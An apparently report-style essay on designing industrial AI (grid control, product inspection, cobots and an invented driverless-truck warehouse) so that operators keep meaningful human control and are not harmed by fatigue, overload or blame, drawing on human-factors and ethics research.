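# Designing industrial AI for human control and operator wellbeing

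## Supervising AI in factories, warehouses and control rooms

Industrial AI is software that recommends or makes decisions in physical operations, such as which power line to relieve, which circuit board to scrap or which aisle a driverless truck should take. People still work with most of it. They approve its advice, check its results, stand next to the machines it moves, or watch a fleet of them from a desk. In this report, an operator is anyone who runs, supervises or works directly with an industrial system.

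People who supervise industrial AI should keep meaningful control of the system, and the work should not harm them. Engineers cannot design from these two principles alone, because the requirements for control and the sources of harm differ a good deal from one job to the next.

Many jobs are involved, though nobody has a firm count. The World Economic Forum's *New Human-Machine Collaboration Framework to Prepare Industrial Workforce for Intelligent Factories* (2026) covers more than 80 industrial jobs and expects three in four to "evolve", though that term is vague. The Forum's companion playbook, *Human-Machine Collaboration in Industrial Operations*, is more specific. It describes human work shifting towards judgement, accountability, governance and handling exceptions, while software handles routine cases.

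### Four jobs

A company that runs a high-voltage grid has to prevent congestion, which means keeping its lines from overloading, since one overloaded line can set off failures in others and cause a blackout. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI tools to help control-room staff do this. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* names the grid company TenneT as a user. The software looks up to 24 hours ahead, searches for ways to prevent congestion, and shows the operator several plans with their advantages and drawbacks side by side. One plan may be safer for the grid and another simpler to carry out. The operator chooses a plan and carries it out. The tool offers several because an operator who gets a single recommendation can only accept or reject it, and may start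 doing one or the other by habit.

This arrangement is known as human in the loop, meaning that the system cannot act until a person decides or approves.

AI advice can be much narrower than that. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, built a simulated formaldehyde plant and recruited 47 people to run it, some with AI support and some without. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a tank fails and the operator has to adjust the inflow of nitrogen by hand. The AI panel shows the likely root cause, sometimes before any alarm sounds, along with a shortened procedure and the exact value to set. The operator acknowledges the advice and makes the adjustment. If the exact value falls outside the plausible range given by a second model, which was built from expert knowledge, the panel shows only the range.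 Abbas and colleagues report that people with AI support perceived a lower workload and understood the situation better in the scenarios tested. These lasted only 15 to 18 minutes, so the results are limited evidence about an eight-hour shift.

The approval step may not last. Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, first used its Optimizer to advise staff on activating control energy, the reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance. The project team aimed to have staff use the tool in a larger share of cases, and the company later turned it into a fully automated "autopilot". A person who watches a system act by itself and can intervene is "on the loop". Leyli-abadi and colleagues would allow GridOptions to move in that direction only after it has proved reliable, robust and explainable. A high usage rate is weaker evidence, because it shows only that operators accepted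 the advice, some of which may have been bad.

The second job is inspecting products in an electronics factory. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, copied a real inspection task at Siemens and gave it to one full shift of workers. A model scored each product from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). Inspectors saw the score, a picture of the product and a reference picture of a good one, then approved or rejected the product. In one of the two versions of the task, they also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking where the model located the suspected fault. Each inspector had 35 minutes for 200 images, which matches conditions on the factory floor, and typically spent about five seconds on an image.

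Inspectors who saw only the score overruled 86.4% of the model's wrong calls, while those who also saw the heatmap overruled 96.9%. The score-only group also overruled many correct calls and ended up less accurate than the model alone (88.6% against 95.6%, averaging the accuracy on good and on defective products). Inspectors with the heatmap were slightly more accurate than the model.

Inspectors may also come to check the AI model more than the parts themselves. *Human in the AI Loop in Production Environments* (Emmanouilidis, Waschull and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan at Philips for robots with cameras to check each part while people move on to more demanding tasks. The trials behind the plan used only 400 images and simulated people labelling new pictures and picking out the cases that were hard for the model to learn.

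A collaborative robot, or cobot, is an arm built to work within reach of a person instead of behind a fence. Its software may choose how to grip a part, which path to take, and when to slow down because somebody is close. It may also assign tasks. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) mentions a system that divides tasks between person and robot as work goes on, and models the person's fatigue as a fixed curve, regardless of their condition that day. The technician beside a cobot sees the arm and perhaps a status light and a small screen, rather than a queue of recommendations at a desk. They often learn what the robot will do next by watching it start. They can stop the arm, pause it, teach it the movement again, or do the task by hand, but they have to respond while their hands are busy with the assembly.

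The fourth job is in a warehouse that is an invention, figures included, and it will serve as the running example. The warehouse has 24 autonomous trucks, driverless forklifts that fetch and stack pallets. Each truck runs for 20 minutes on average before it needs help, because a pallet juts into the aisle, say, or a label will not scan. The truck stops and sends a request, and each request takes a supervisor 2 minutes. ("Supervisor" here means an operator who watches over automated machines and steps in when needed. It does not mean a line manager.)

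The software decides the trucks' routes and speeds, the order of jobs and, less visibly, what counts as a reason to call for help. The supervisor's screen shows a map of the floor, a list of waiting requests and the camera view from any truck. The supervisor can release a truck, reroute it, drive it remotely, send a colleague to move a pallet, or halt the whole fleet.

Engineers call this supervisory control. A computer runs the process from moment to moment, while a person sets its goals, watches and intervenes. The supervisor can be both on the loop and in the loop within the same minute. They are on the loop for the trucks that are moving and in the loop for any truck that has stopped, because it will not move again until someone decides what it should do.

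Mental workload is the demand a task places on a person's attention and thinking, relative to their capacity. Strain is the effect of work demands on the person, such as fatigue, monotony or anxiety. With six requests waiting, the truck supervisor has a high workload. On a quiet night the workload may be close to nothing, but the supervisor may still go home worn out, because watching for something that rarely happens is also tiring. A design that only reduces workload can therefore leave strain unchanged or increase it.

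### Two meanings of monitoring

People in this field use "monitoring" to mean both an operator watching machines, which is part of the job, and machines collecting data about the operator. That data may be used for safety, scheduling or discipline, depending on who holds it.

While participants watched the process in a simulated formaldehyde plant, a smartwatch recorded their pulse and skin response and an eye tracker followed their gaze. Abbas and colleagues propose a further model that would assess operators while they supervise the system. It would use the plant's logs and the operator's clicks to predict whether the operator is about to fail, and would then suggest handing some of the work to the automation.

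Worker monitoring is better at measuring physical strain than mental load, according to the evidence Pereira and colleagues collected. They cite a trial in which wearable sensors predicted the physical fatigue of 43 workers in a working factory, although models trained on one demographic group did markedly worse on others. Cameras can score posture without sensors on the body, but so far they have mostly done so under laboratory conditions. For mental load, they cite a 2025 review that found no method that was reliable across different workplaces. They also found no documented and validated system that feeds live measurements of workers into scheduling and lets the workers respond. Their survey leaves out proprietary systems, so a company may well have built one. Published research has yet to show that a designer can protect the truck supervisor by measuring stress and adjusting the fleet.

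"Supervision" for the first meaning and "worker monitoring" for the second avoid most of the confusion.

### The ironies of automation

The best-known account of what goes wrong in supervisory jobs is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is about process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge uses "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to what one would expect. Her main irony is that automating a process can increase the problems with its human operator.

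A designer who thinks of operators as slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible. This leaves operators with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people do them well. In practice, operators have to check that the automatic system is working and, when it is not, take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over manual control requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator changes a setting with few movements and the plant settles smoothly at its new level, whereas a novice overshoots and the output swings around the target. An operator who once ran the plant by hand but has since spent years watching it run automatically may have become a novice again. If that operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong with the process, so the task requires more skill than usual from someone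 who is out of practice.

Knowledge also fades without use. People retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Operators also need shorter-lived knowledge of what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to acquire it. An operator who has to respond to an alarm immediately must act on very little information.

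Bainbridge thought it was no easier for the operator to only watch and leave the difficult part to others. If very little happens on a display, people cannot keep their attention on it for much more than half an hour. Watching also poses a logical problem that better displays cannot entirely solve. The computer makes the decisions because it is faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so a person cannot check each decision as it comes and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable in general. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is hard to see what that person should judge by.

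Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in and so get almost no practice at work. She suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. Since no one can simulate an unknown fault, she wanted training to teach general strategies. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, so that an automatic controller does not hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it is too late to correct.

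Bainbridge supports her argument with examples and does not estimate how much skill people lose or how quickly, but the argument has lasted. *The ironies of automation*, a 2012 review covering case studies from three domains, concluded that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use "irony" to mean a solution that makes the problem bigger. They apply the idea to human factors engineering's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation, a list that includes most of what Bainbridge recommended.

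The argument applies more strongly to some of the four jobs than to others. Bainbridge accepted that frequent alarms keep an operator in practice, and the Siemens inspector, who looks at every product, gets practice all day. Under the Philips plan, much of that practice would disappear. The grid operator still carries out plans but may draw up fewer of them. This is one reason to favor Leyli-abadi and colleagues' suggestion to let operators enter their own plans and compare them with the tool's.

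The truck supervisor gets plenty of practice handling requests, which arrive all through the shift, but they are about blocked aisles and unreadable labels. A truck that misjudges a load and drives on sends no request, so this practice does not prepare the supervisor to notice the error.

### What the manufacturer decides and what the employer decides

Some remedies are up to the company that makes the system, and others are up to the company that uses it. The manufacturer decides what the software does without asking, what the screen shows, how a person stops the machine and how obvious it is when the machine fails. The employer sets staffing, shifts and targets, and so decides how many machines each supervisor has, how long each turn at the screen lasts, whether there is time for practice, and what happens to an inspector who stops the line and turns out to be wrong. The law also gives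 the two companies separate duties.

The Siemens task involves both kinds of decision. The supplier can provide a heatmap, while the factory decides how many minutes an inspector gets for 200 images. Emmanouilidis and colleagues, who write for both system developers and work designers, list qualities that a job should have after AI is introduced, including autonomy, variety, feedback and a level of complexity that neither bores nor exhausts the worker. Neither company can provide all of these alone. For example, the supplier can give the inspector autonomy through a button that overrules the model, but the factory can set a target so tight that nobody has time to use it.

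Employers sometimes partly design the AI systems they use. According to a July 2026 column in Business Standard, operators at the Indian pharmaceutical firm ACG enter machine settings that a model recommends, then use the results to refine the model.

In the warehouse, the 20 minutes between requests depend mostly on the manufacturer's software, which determines how much a truck can sort out alone, though the employer can lengthen the interval by keeping the aisles clear. The manufacturer affects the 2 minutes per request through the camera view and controls, and the employer affects them through training. The employer also chooses how many trucks there are and how many supervisors share them. If the manufacturer tests its screens with one person supervising six trucks and the employer then gives one supervisor all 24, the test doesn't show whether the screens are suitable for that workload.

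## What meaningful human control demands of a system

A supervisor overseeing all 24 trucks can still halt the whole fleet with a button. In debates about weapons, diplomats and lawyers have argued for more than a decade over whether a button like that amounts to control.

In 2012 the US Department of Defense required autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this requirement arguably the first official reference to human control. It adds that the US Department of Transportation later stopped assuming that automated vehicles need human control.

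The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that from 2013 published papers calling for such control over every individual attack. According to Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, the case for it rested on the premises that it is wrong to let a machine apply force with no human control, and that some forms of human control are too weak to count. Someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, does not meaningfully control the weapon. Many governments liked the phrase, partly because they could support it without banning all autonomy or agreeing on what autonomy is. They could also support it without agreeing on what makes control meaningful.

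The idea has since spread well beyond weapons, and *Human-controllable AI* (2025) treats it as a principle for AI systems in general. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews how it is applied in defence, automated driving and healthcare, chosen as the most advanced fields, and the review leaves out manufacturing and energy. An engineer who wants to use the idea in a factory therefore has a well-developed theory but few worked examples to follow.

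### Tracking and tracing

Most of that theory goes back to *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical account of when people are responsible for their actions. On that account, a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may see an excellent reason to go into the street and help a stranger, but be unable to go. A victim of brainwashing may respond well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control over it.

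Tracking means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts those reasons depend on. For the facts, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven borrow a test from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a truck's software reports whether a person is in the aisle. It tracks that fact if it would report a person whenever one was there, and would not report one if the aisle were empty. A good record is not enough to show this, because the test also covers circumstances that haven't occurred. They give the example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies in photographs without a mistake, but did so by the snow behind the wolves. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Trucks that have never hit anyone may likewise have been braking for reflective vests, and might not brake for a visitor in a dark coat. A tester has to vary the circumstances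 to find out what the trucks are responding to.

The system must also change its behaviour when people's reasons change. If the warehouse starts to store glass, there is a new reason to take corners slowly, and the trucks need some way to act on it.

The condition requires human reasons but does not specify whose. They may belong to a designer, a legislator or an employer. A truck that does not exceed the site speed limit even when a supervisor orders it to can still be under meaningful human control, because it responds to the reasons of the people who set the limit. Somebody has to decide in advance whose reasons take priority in such a conflict.

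Tracking does not make a system good, either. A commander may carry out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that this weapon is under meaningful human control, since it does what the commander wants. An employer could similarly have trucks deliver pallets so fast that the packers must exhaust themselves to keep up. The trucks would track the employer's reasons perfectly, and the work would still harm the packers.

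Tracing means that the system's behaviour leads back to at least one person who designs or uses it and can answer for it. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible. The behaviour can trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for having chosen to drink before driving.

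A company can easily satisfy each half of this condition with a different person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so nobody meets the full condition. In the warehouse, the manufacturer's engineers may know that the trucks misjudge badly stacked loads but assume that the site checks the loads. The site manager may accept responsibility for accidents but assume that the trucks can handle any load.

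Neither condition requires a person to watch the system while it runs. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) argues that even a system with nobody in or on the loop can remain under meaningful human control if it extends its user's will instead of replacing it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing "control" with "command", because it seems paradoxical to deploy an autonomous system and then restrict it so that people can control it. But that paper defines control as direct oversight and intervention by an operator. On the 2018 account, people can also exercise control through the system's surroundings, for example by building separate lanes so that an automated car never meets a cyclist. Similarly, a warehouse can keep people on foot out of certain aisles without limiting the autonomy of the trucks there.

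### Four properties an engineer can build

Tracking and tracing still give an engineer little guidance on what to build. A team of engineers, computer scientists, designers and philosophers later worked out four properties that a system needs to meet them, using automated cars and AI-based hiring as test cases. In the team's view, a system that completely lacks any one of these properties is not under meaningful human control, though a system that has all four may still fall short. Each property can become a requirement for the warehouse, with a condition, a threshold and a test. The thresholds here are illustrations.

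One property is an explicit boundary on where and when the system works, set on moral as well as technical grounds. Engineers of automated cars already define an "operational design domain", the roads, weather and traffic that the automation can cope with. The team adds the situations in which the automation ought to operate. An aisle where a colleague is freeing a jammed pallet may be wide enough for a truck to pass, but the truck should stay out. The requirement could be that no truck enters an aisle while someone is on foot in it. To test this, people in different clothes walk into the aisles and crouch behind pallets while the trucks are working, and the system fails if a truck enters an occupied aisle even once.

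The kind of control a system needs can vary with the situation. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini reject a single level of control for all weapons and all uses. As Calvert describes their approach, people can confine a system to a set operating area, monitor it and intervene when needed, or keep every critical decision for themselves. A warehouse could confine trucks to aisles closed to people, have a supervisor monitor them in shared areas, and require a person's approval before a truck lifts a damaged pallet.

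The people and the software also need compatible representations of the task, each other's abilities and who is in charge. In an automated car, the driver may believe the car is steering while the software treats the driver as being in control. The same mismatch could occur in the warehouse each time a supervisor finishes driving a truck remotely and turns to the next request. The requirement could be that the supervisor always knows who is driving each truck after a recent handover. A tester can check this by freezing the screen at random moments in a busy shift and asking the supervisor, with any wrong answer counted as a failure. The truck's software needs an adequate representation of people too, and its designers have to decide whether a person's position is enough or whether the software must also recognise that someone is kneeling with their back turned.

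The third property concerns ability, authority and responsibility. People should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

No one can measure these on one scale, but the order is useful. It broke down in the Boeing 737 Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots had authority over the aircraft without the knowledge they needed to use it. *Designing Automated Vehicle and Traffic Systems towards Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, Johnsen and George, 2023) lists among the causes faulty sensors, poor design and testing, and pilots who did not know about the new automatic control system and could not intervene successfully.

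For the warehouse, the requirement could be that the employer holds supervisors accountable for preventing a type of accident only if they have shown they can prevent it. A tester would stage the accident with a dummy, without warning, while the supervisor is overseeing the full fleet and handling the usual queue of requests. If supervisors fail to stop the truck in time in more than one of every 20 trials, the employer would have to change the job or find another way to prevent the accident.

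The last property is a link between what the machine does and what people decided, and it has to work in both directions. People who make a decision with moral consequences should know at the time that they are responsible for those consequences. An investigator who starts from an accident should be able to find the decisions behind it. For any truck movement in the past year, the site could be required to establish within one working day which setting or instruction caused it, who approved that setting or instruction, and what they knew about the risks. The tester would check this by picking ten movements at random and trying to trace each one.

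If these records include every click at the supervisor's desk but not why the employer chose that number of trucks or why the manufacturer chose that threshold for calling for help, no investigation will get past the supervisor's actions.

### Keeping control as the system changes

A warehouse system can pass all these tests on opening day, but people can still lose control of it a year later, after a software update, a staff cut and a change in the goods. The nine principles in Calvert's review, which include tracking and tracing, deal with this better than the four properties do. Calvert also wants designers to consider the whole system, including the organisations that govern it, instead of one machine and one operator. They should distinguish "proximal" people and machines, which are close to the operation, from "distal" people such as designers and regulators, who influence it from further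 away. The roles of person and machine should be explicit wherever they share control. People with a stake in the system should help design and evaluate it, and the idea of meaningful human control should guide both the design and the evaluation.

Calvert then distinguishes two ways control can improve. In distal updating, someone at a distance makes a deliberate change, as when the manufacturer alters the software after a near miss or the employer retrains its staff. In proximal updating, the supervisor learns from experience, and the software may too. Their learning can conflict. If the trucks learn to squeeze past pallets that used to stop them, the supervisor's expectations of them are out of date, although nobody decided to change anything. A site that uses such software would have to repeat its tests at intervals.

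The remaining principle is redundancy, which means having a backup for when something fails. Calvert notes that the theory of meaningful human control did not previously include it, and suggests that a user or a remote supervisor can be the backup. It is doubtful that the truck supervisor could also fill this role, because clearing requests is already a full job.

Calvert derived the principles by comparing concepts in the literature, not from trials. They are useful as a checklist, but contain no evidence of how much each one improves control.

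### The person who oversees

Sterz and colleagues consider a person an effective overseer if and only if four conditions hold, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises. Causal power is having the means to intervene and reduce a risk. Epistemic access is knowing enough to recognise the risk and deal with it. Self-control is being in charge of one's own conduct, which a drunk or exhausted person is not. Fitting intentions are the motivation to do the job properly. Because all four are necessary, strength in one cannot make up for the absence of another.

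Meaningful human control requires a supervisor to have self-control and fitting intentions, so it depends on their fatigue and motivation. An employer who keeps a supervisor at the screen until they can no longer concentrate weakens control over the trucks, even if every sensor and button works. The specification that includes the stop button should therefore also include the longest permitted turn at the screen. For anyone the company relies on as an overseer, wellbeing and control overlap, although this report has so far treated wellbeing as a separate principle that an employer could violate without weakening control.

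A job can undermine several conditions, as it does on ships that use dynamic positioning, software that holds the ship in place. Calvert and colleagues report that its operators described their work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When something went wrong, many alarms sounded at once and the operators had trouble getting an overview. Long boredom makes it harder to stay alert and motivated, and a burst of alarms then takes away epistemic access when the operator needs it.

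Faas and colleagues studied motivation more directly. In four workshops, small groups of psychologists and computer scientists checked an AI system's marks on student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often checked every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's weaknesses or making sure that borderline cases got a fair mark. They said they needed a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a chance to contribute something meaningful, and contact with others doing the same job.

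The workshops were small, concerned exam marking and explored what overseers want. They suggest that how an employer arranges oversight affects whether people care about it, but they do not show that a more satisfying screen would prevent accidents in a warehouse.

Fitting intentions are hard to test because nobody can inspect a supervisor's motives, but a tester can inspect the supervisor's incentives. If halting the fleet lowers the supervisor's bonus or leads to an awkward conversation with a manager, the employer gives the supervisor a reason to hesitate. A workable requirement is that the employer never penalises a stop made in good faith, which the tester can check against pay rules and records of past stops.

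### A stop button and no time to use it

Suppose one supervisor oversees all 24 trucks. If every truck kept running, the fleet would send about 24 requests in 20 minutes, and these would take 48 minutes to handle, so there is always a queue. One truck has picked up a pallet badly and is carrying the leaning load towards a colleague on foot. The load will fall within seconds, but the truck has not sent a request because its software has not detected a problem. The supervisor has a working stop button within reach but is looking through another truck's camera at a label that will not scan.

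Epistemic access fails because the map shows a truck moving along its route as it should, and the only camera view that would reveal the danger is not on the screen.

Causal power also fails on any reading that includes time. The condition is about the means to reduce a risk, and although pressing the button would stop the truck, the risk will be over before the supervisor can press it. Calvert and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers, with only one car to attend to, took between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from automation. These figures do not transfer directly to a warehouse, but a supervisor who must first find the right truck among 24 is unlikely to be faster.

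The conditions of self-control and fitting intentions may or may not be met. A supervisor two hours into the shift may be alert and conscientious, but that would make no difference here. After eight hours of a constant queue, or under a bonus scheme that penalizes stops, these conditions may fail as well.

Tracking fails in the truck itself, because the truck's behaviour does not respond to the strong reason against carrying an unstable load past a person. The manufacturer could fix this with a sensor that detects a leaning load and stops the truck, even if the supervisor reacted no faster.

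Tracing depends on people who do not directly supervise the system. If the site manager knew that the trucks misjudge loads and that one supervisor could not catch every mistake, and accepted responsibility for running the site that way, the accident traces to the manager, even if the decision was a bad one. If the manager was relying on the supervisor and the manufacturer was relying on the manager, tracing fails. Naming the supervisor in the job description as the person responsible for preventing collisions would not fix this, and it would break the rule that responsibility must not exceed ability.

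A larger or closer button would not change this. The employer can give each supervisor fewer trucks or keep people out of the aisles where trucks carry loads, and the manufacturer can make the trucks better at detecting their own errors. Until one of them makes such a change, neither should list the supervisor as protection against this accident.

### Blame and false reassurance

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this supervisor's position "moral crumple zones". She argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology and the companies behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. She developed the idea from accidents such as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France flight 447, where the public focused more on the operators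 than on the systems they had to work with.

The language of meaningful human control can invite companies to create what Elish calls a crumple zone, where operators take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Amoroso and Tamburrini want people to keep three roles in relation to weapons: "fail-safe actor", "accountability attractor" and "moral agency enactor". A company creates a crumple zone if it gives its operators the accountability without the ability to act as a fail-safe.

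Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that tracing requires people who are "capable and motivated" to prevent harm, not just someone to blame after an accident. On this view, an operator who can only take the blame is a sign that meaningful human control is missing. That is right in theory, but it will not help a supervisor whose employer points to the stop button and a signed job description. Better protection comes from trial results, gathered before the accident, that show what a person in that job could and could not prevent, and from a record of who decided on 24 trucks.

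Ben Green objects to oversight rules themselves. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. He argues that the policies do harm because a human check makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. He would require an agency to justify an algorithm, and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before using it. His concern applies equally to industrial rules, including Article 14 of the EU AI Act, if companies can satisfy them by putting a person in front of a screen.

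Much of the reply to Green is agreement. The tracking condition applies to the machine, so a truck that cannot recognise an unstable load fails it no matter how many people are watching. Trials with a full fleet would provide the kind of evidence Green asks for. They are easier to run in a warehouse than in a welfare office, because a failed stop is easy to see, while a wrong welfare decision may take years to surface.

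There is also some evidence that oversight can work. The Siemens inspectors did slightly better than the model when they had a heatmap, but worse than the model when they had only its score. Both arrangements would satisfy a rule that merely requires a person to approve each product.

Green's objection still has some force because nobody has settled how much control is enough. The paper that proposes the four properties treats each as a matter of degree and leaves the sufficient amount to be worked out case by case. A company can therefore do a little about each property and claim to have meaningful human control, unless a regulator, a standard or a contract sets the thresholds.

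## How supervising automation causes fatigue and stress

A tired supervisor has less control over the trucks, so anyone designing for human control needs to know what causes fatigue. Long hours tire supervisors, but so can watching a screen on which nothing happens, working through a queue that never empties, or worrying about accidents they could not prevent. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse.

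### Watching for rare events

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on watching an uneventful display goes back to wartime research. Radar operators on anti-submarine patrols seemed to miss more signals as a patrol went on, so the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised a laboratory test, which he reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one each second, and pressed a key when it jumped two steps at once. The test lasted two hours, with 12 double jumps at irregular intervals in every half hour. Participants missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half hour, about 26% in the second, and only slightly more after that.

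Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. Mackworth also found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest stayed close to their starting level. A telephone call partway through the test, asking the person to try harder, improved detection for a while.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), a review of earlier experiments, Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews concluded that watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than the person can restore it. An older view was that people drift off because watching is easy and barely occupies them. The 2008 review found that people who have just finished a watch tend to rate its workload as high, with mental demand and frustration contributing most. They also report feeling less engaged and more distressed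 than before they started. Ultrasound measurements show that blood flow to the brain slows as detection gets worse, but stays fairly steady in people who look at the same display without having to detect anything.

The rival account is that people get bored and their minds wander. In *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention* (2015), David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek propose that people become less able to keep their attention on the task, although their capacity for attention does not run out. More of that capacity then goes to daydreaming, which the researchers consider the mind's default.

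If watching drains a mental resource, as Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue, a harder task should drain it faster, but if the problem is boredom, a harder task might hold people's attention better. Experiments have often found that detection falls faster when signals come quickly and people have to compare each one with something held in memory, which supports the resource account. Mackworth's telephone call fits the boredom account better, since a call can give someone a reason to concentrate but cannot restore a drained resource. One reply is that people can draw on reserves for a short time when asked.

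Both explanations may be partly right. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani, in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021), found signs that people became more reluctant to report a signal, became worse at telling signals from background, and more often stopped paying attention altogether. An employer doesn't have to settle the dispute before acting, because a rest away from the screen should help in either case. Extra tasks are riskier, because they may relieve boredom but also use up the mental resources needed for watching.

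Part of the truck supervisor's job resembles Mackworth's task. A leaning load that the truck fails to detect is like a double jump of the pointer, but it happens far less often than 12 times in half an hour, and the supervisor may be looking at something else. The laboratory figures therefore do not predict how many leaning loads a supervisor would miss.

### Overload and underload

A supervisor of all 24 trucks has the opposite problem from someone watching Mackworth's clock, because requests arrive faster than one person can clear them, and many are trivial. Teams that defend computer networks have the same problem. They receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them, and say 83% are false alarms, according to a security vendor's figures cited in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026). Nurses in intensive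 care may face 350 alarms per bed per day.

People cope by learning which kinds of alert are nearly always harmless and closing or ignoring them. This is reasonable given their experience, but it means they can miss a real one. According to Conklin and colleagues, overloaded operators give up by either no longer using the display or approving whatever it recommends. The second is more likely in the warehouse, because the truck supervisor cannot easily ignore a stopped truck. After the fortieth unreadable label of the shift, the supervisor may release a truck without looking at the camera.

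Underload is harder to recognise as a problem, because an underloaded supervisor looks comfortable. It occurs when a task demands continuous attention but gives the person very little to do, so attention degrades and reactions slow down. Mark Young and Neville Stanton offered an explanation in *Malleable Attentional Resources Theory* (2002). They used a driving simulator in which the car took over different amounts of the driving, and gave drivers a side task to do when they could spare the attention. As the car did more of the driving, drivers solved less of the side task for each second they spent looking at it. Young and Stanton inferred that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task is easy. If they are right, a supervisor with little to do has less than their full attention available when an emergency begins.

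Supervising automation can be hard even when there is little to do. Stanton, in *Driving Automation and Autonomy*, calls a car that drives itself but needs a driver ready to intervene "the worst of all worlds of automation". Monitoring the car properly can be more demanding than driving it, and the driver still can't do anything else. The same is true for a supervisor on a quiet night who must not read, leave the desk or talk for long to a colleague.

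Moving from idleness to urgent work adds further strain. The supervisor has to work out what is happening while already having to act, after an hour without practice at either. The ship operators who described their work as 99% boredom and 1% panic faced this problem. Better automation may make it worse. Mica Endsley, who studies how people keep track of complex situations, calls this the automation conundrum. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* says that as automation increases and becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it are less likely to know what matters and be able to take over.

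Suppose the manufacturer improves the trucks so much that each runs for several hours before it needs help. The queue disappears and average workload falls, so the site manager's charts would show an improvement. But the supervisor now watches for longer between interventions, knows less about what each truck is doing and gets harder cases. The site would need to redesign the job along with the software.

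Experiments rarely capture the fatigue and stress of supervising automation. Each scenario in Abbas and colleagues' simulated plant was shorter than the first half hour of Mackworth's test. Such a short experiment can show that support helps during a fault, but not how supervising the same plant for months affects a person. The scoping review *Identification and control of potential occupational safety and health hazards* also found little assessment of the hazards AI creates for workers and little systematic study of how to control them.

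Staffing plans leave out some of the work of supervising AI. Lara Shemtob, Advait Sarkar and Kaveh Asanati discuss this in *Human-AI interaction is the new frontier of occupational health*, a January 2026 editorial in *Occupational Medicine*. They expect people who now work independently to end up managing several AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little direction. Management-Issues' *Human-AI interaction* (2026) quotes Shemtob's demand that this work be "quantified, acknowledged and built into roles". Otherwise the hidden work can cancel out the benefit of automating the task.

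The editorial is an argument, mostly about generative AI, and includes no measurements of supervisors. Still, the warehouse could easily make the mistake it describes. A staffing plan that counts only the 2 minutes each request takes would leave out scanning the map between requests, remembering which trucks have had problems, and working out whether a new software version has changed how they drive. British Safety Council's *AI is changing what is expected of humans at work* reports Shemtob's further concern that distance from routine tasks may weaken people's ability to deal with emergencies. Bainbridge made a similar point about process plants four decades earlier.

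### Responsibility without control

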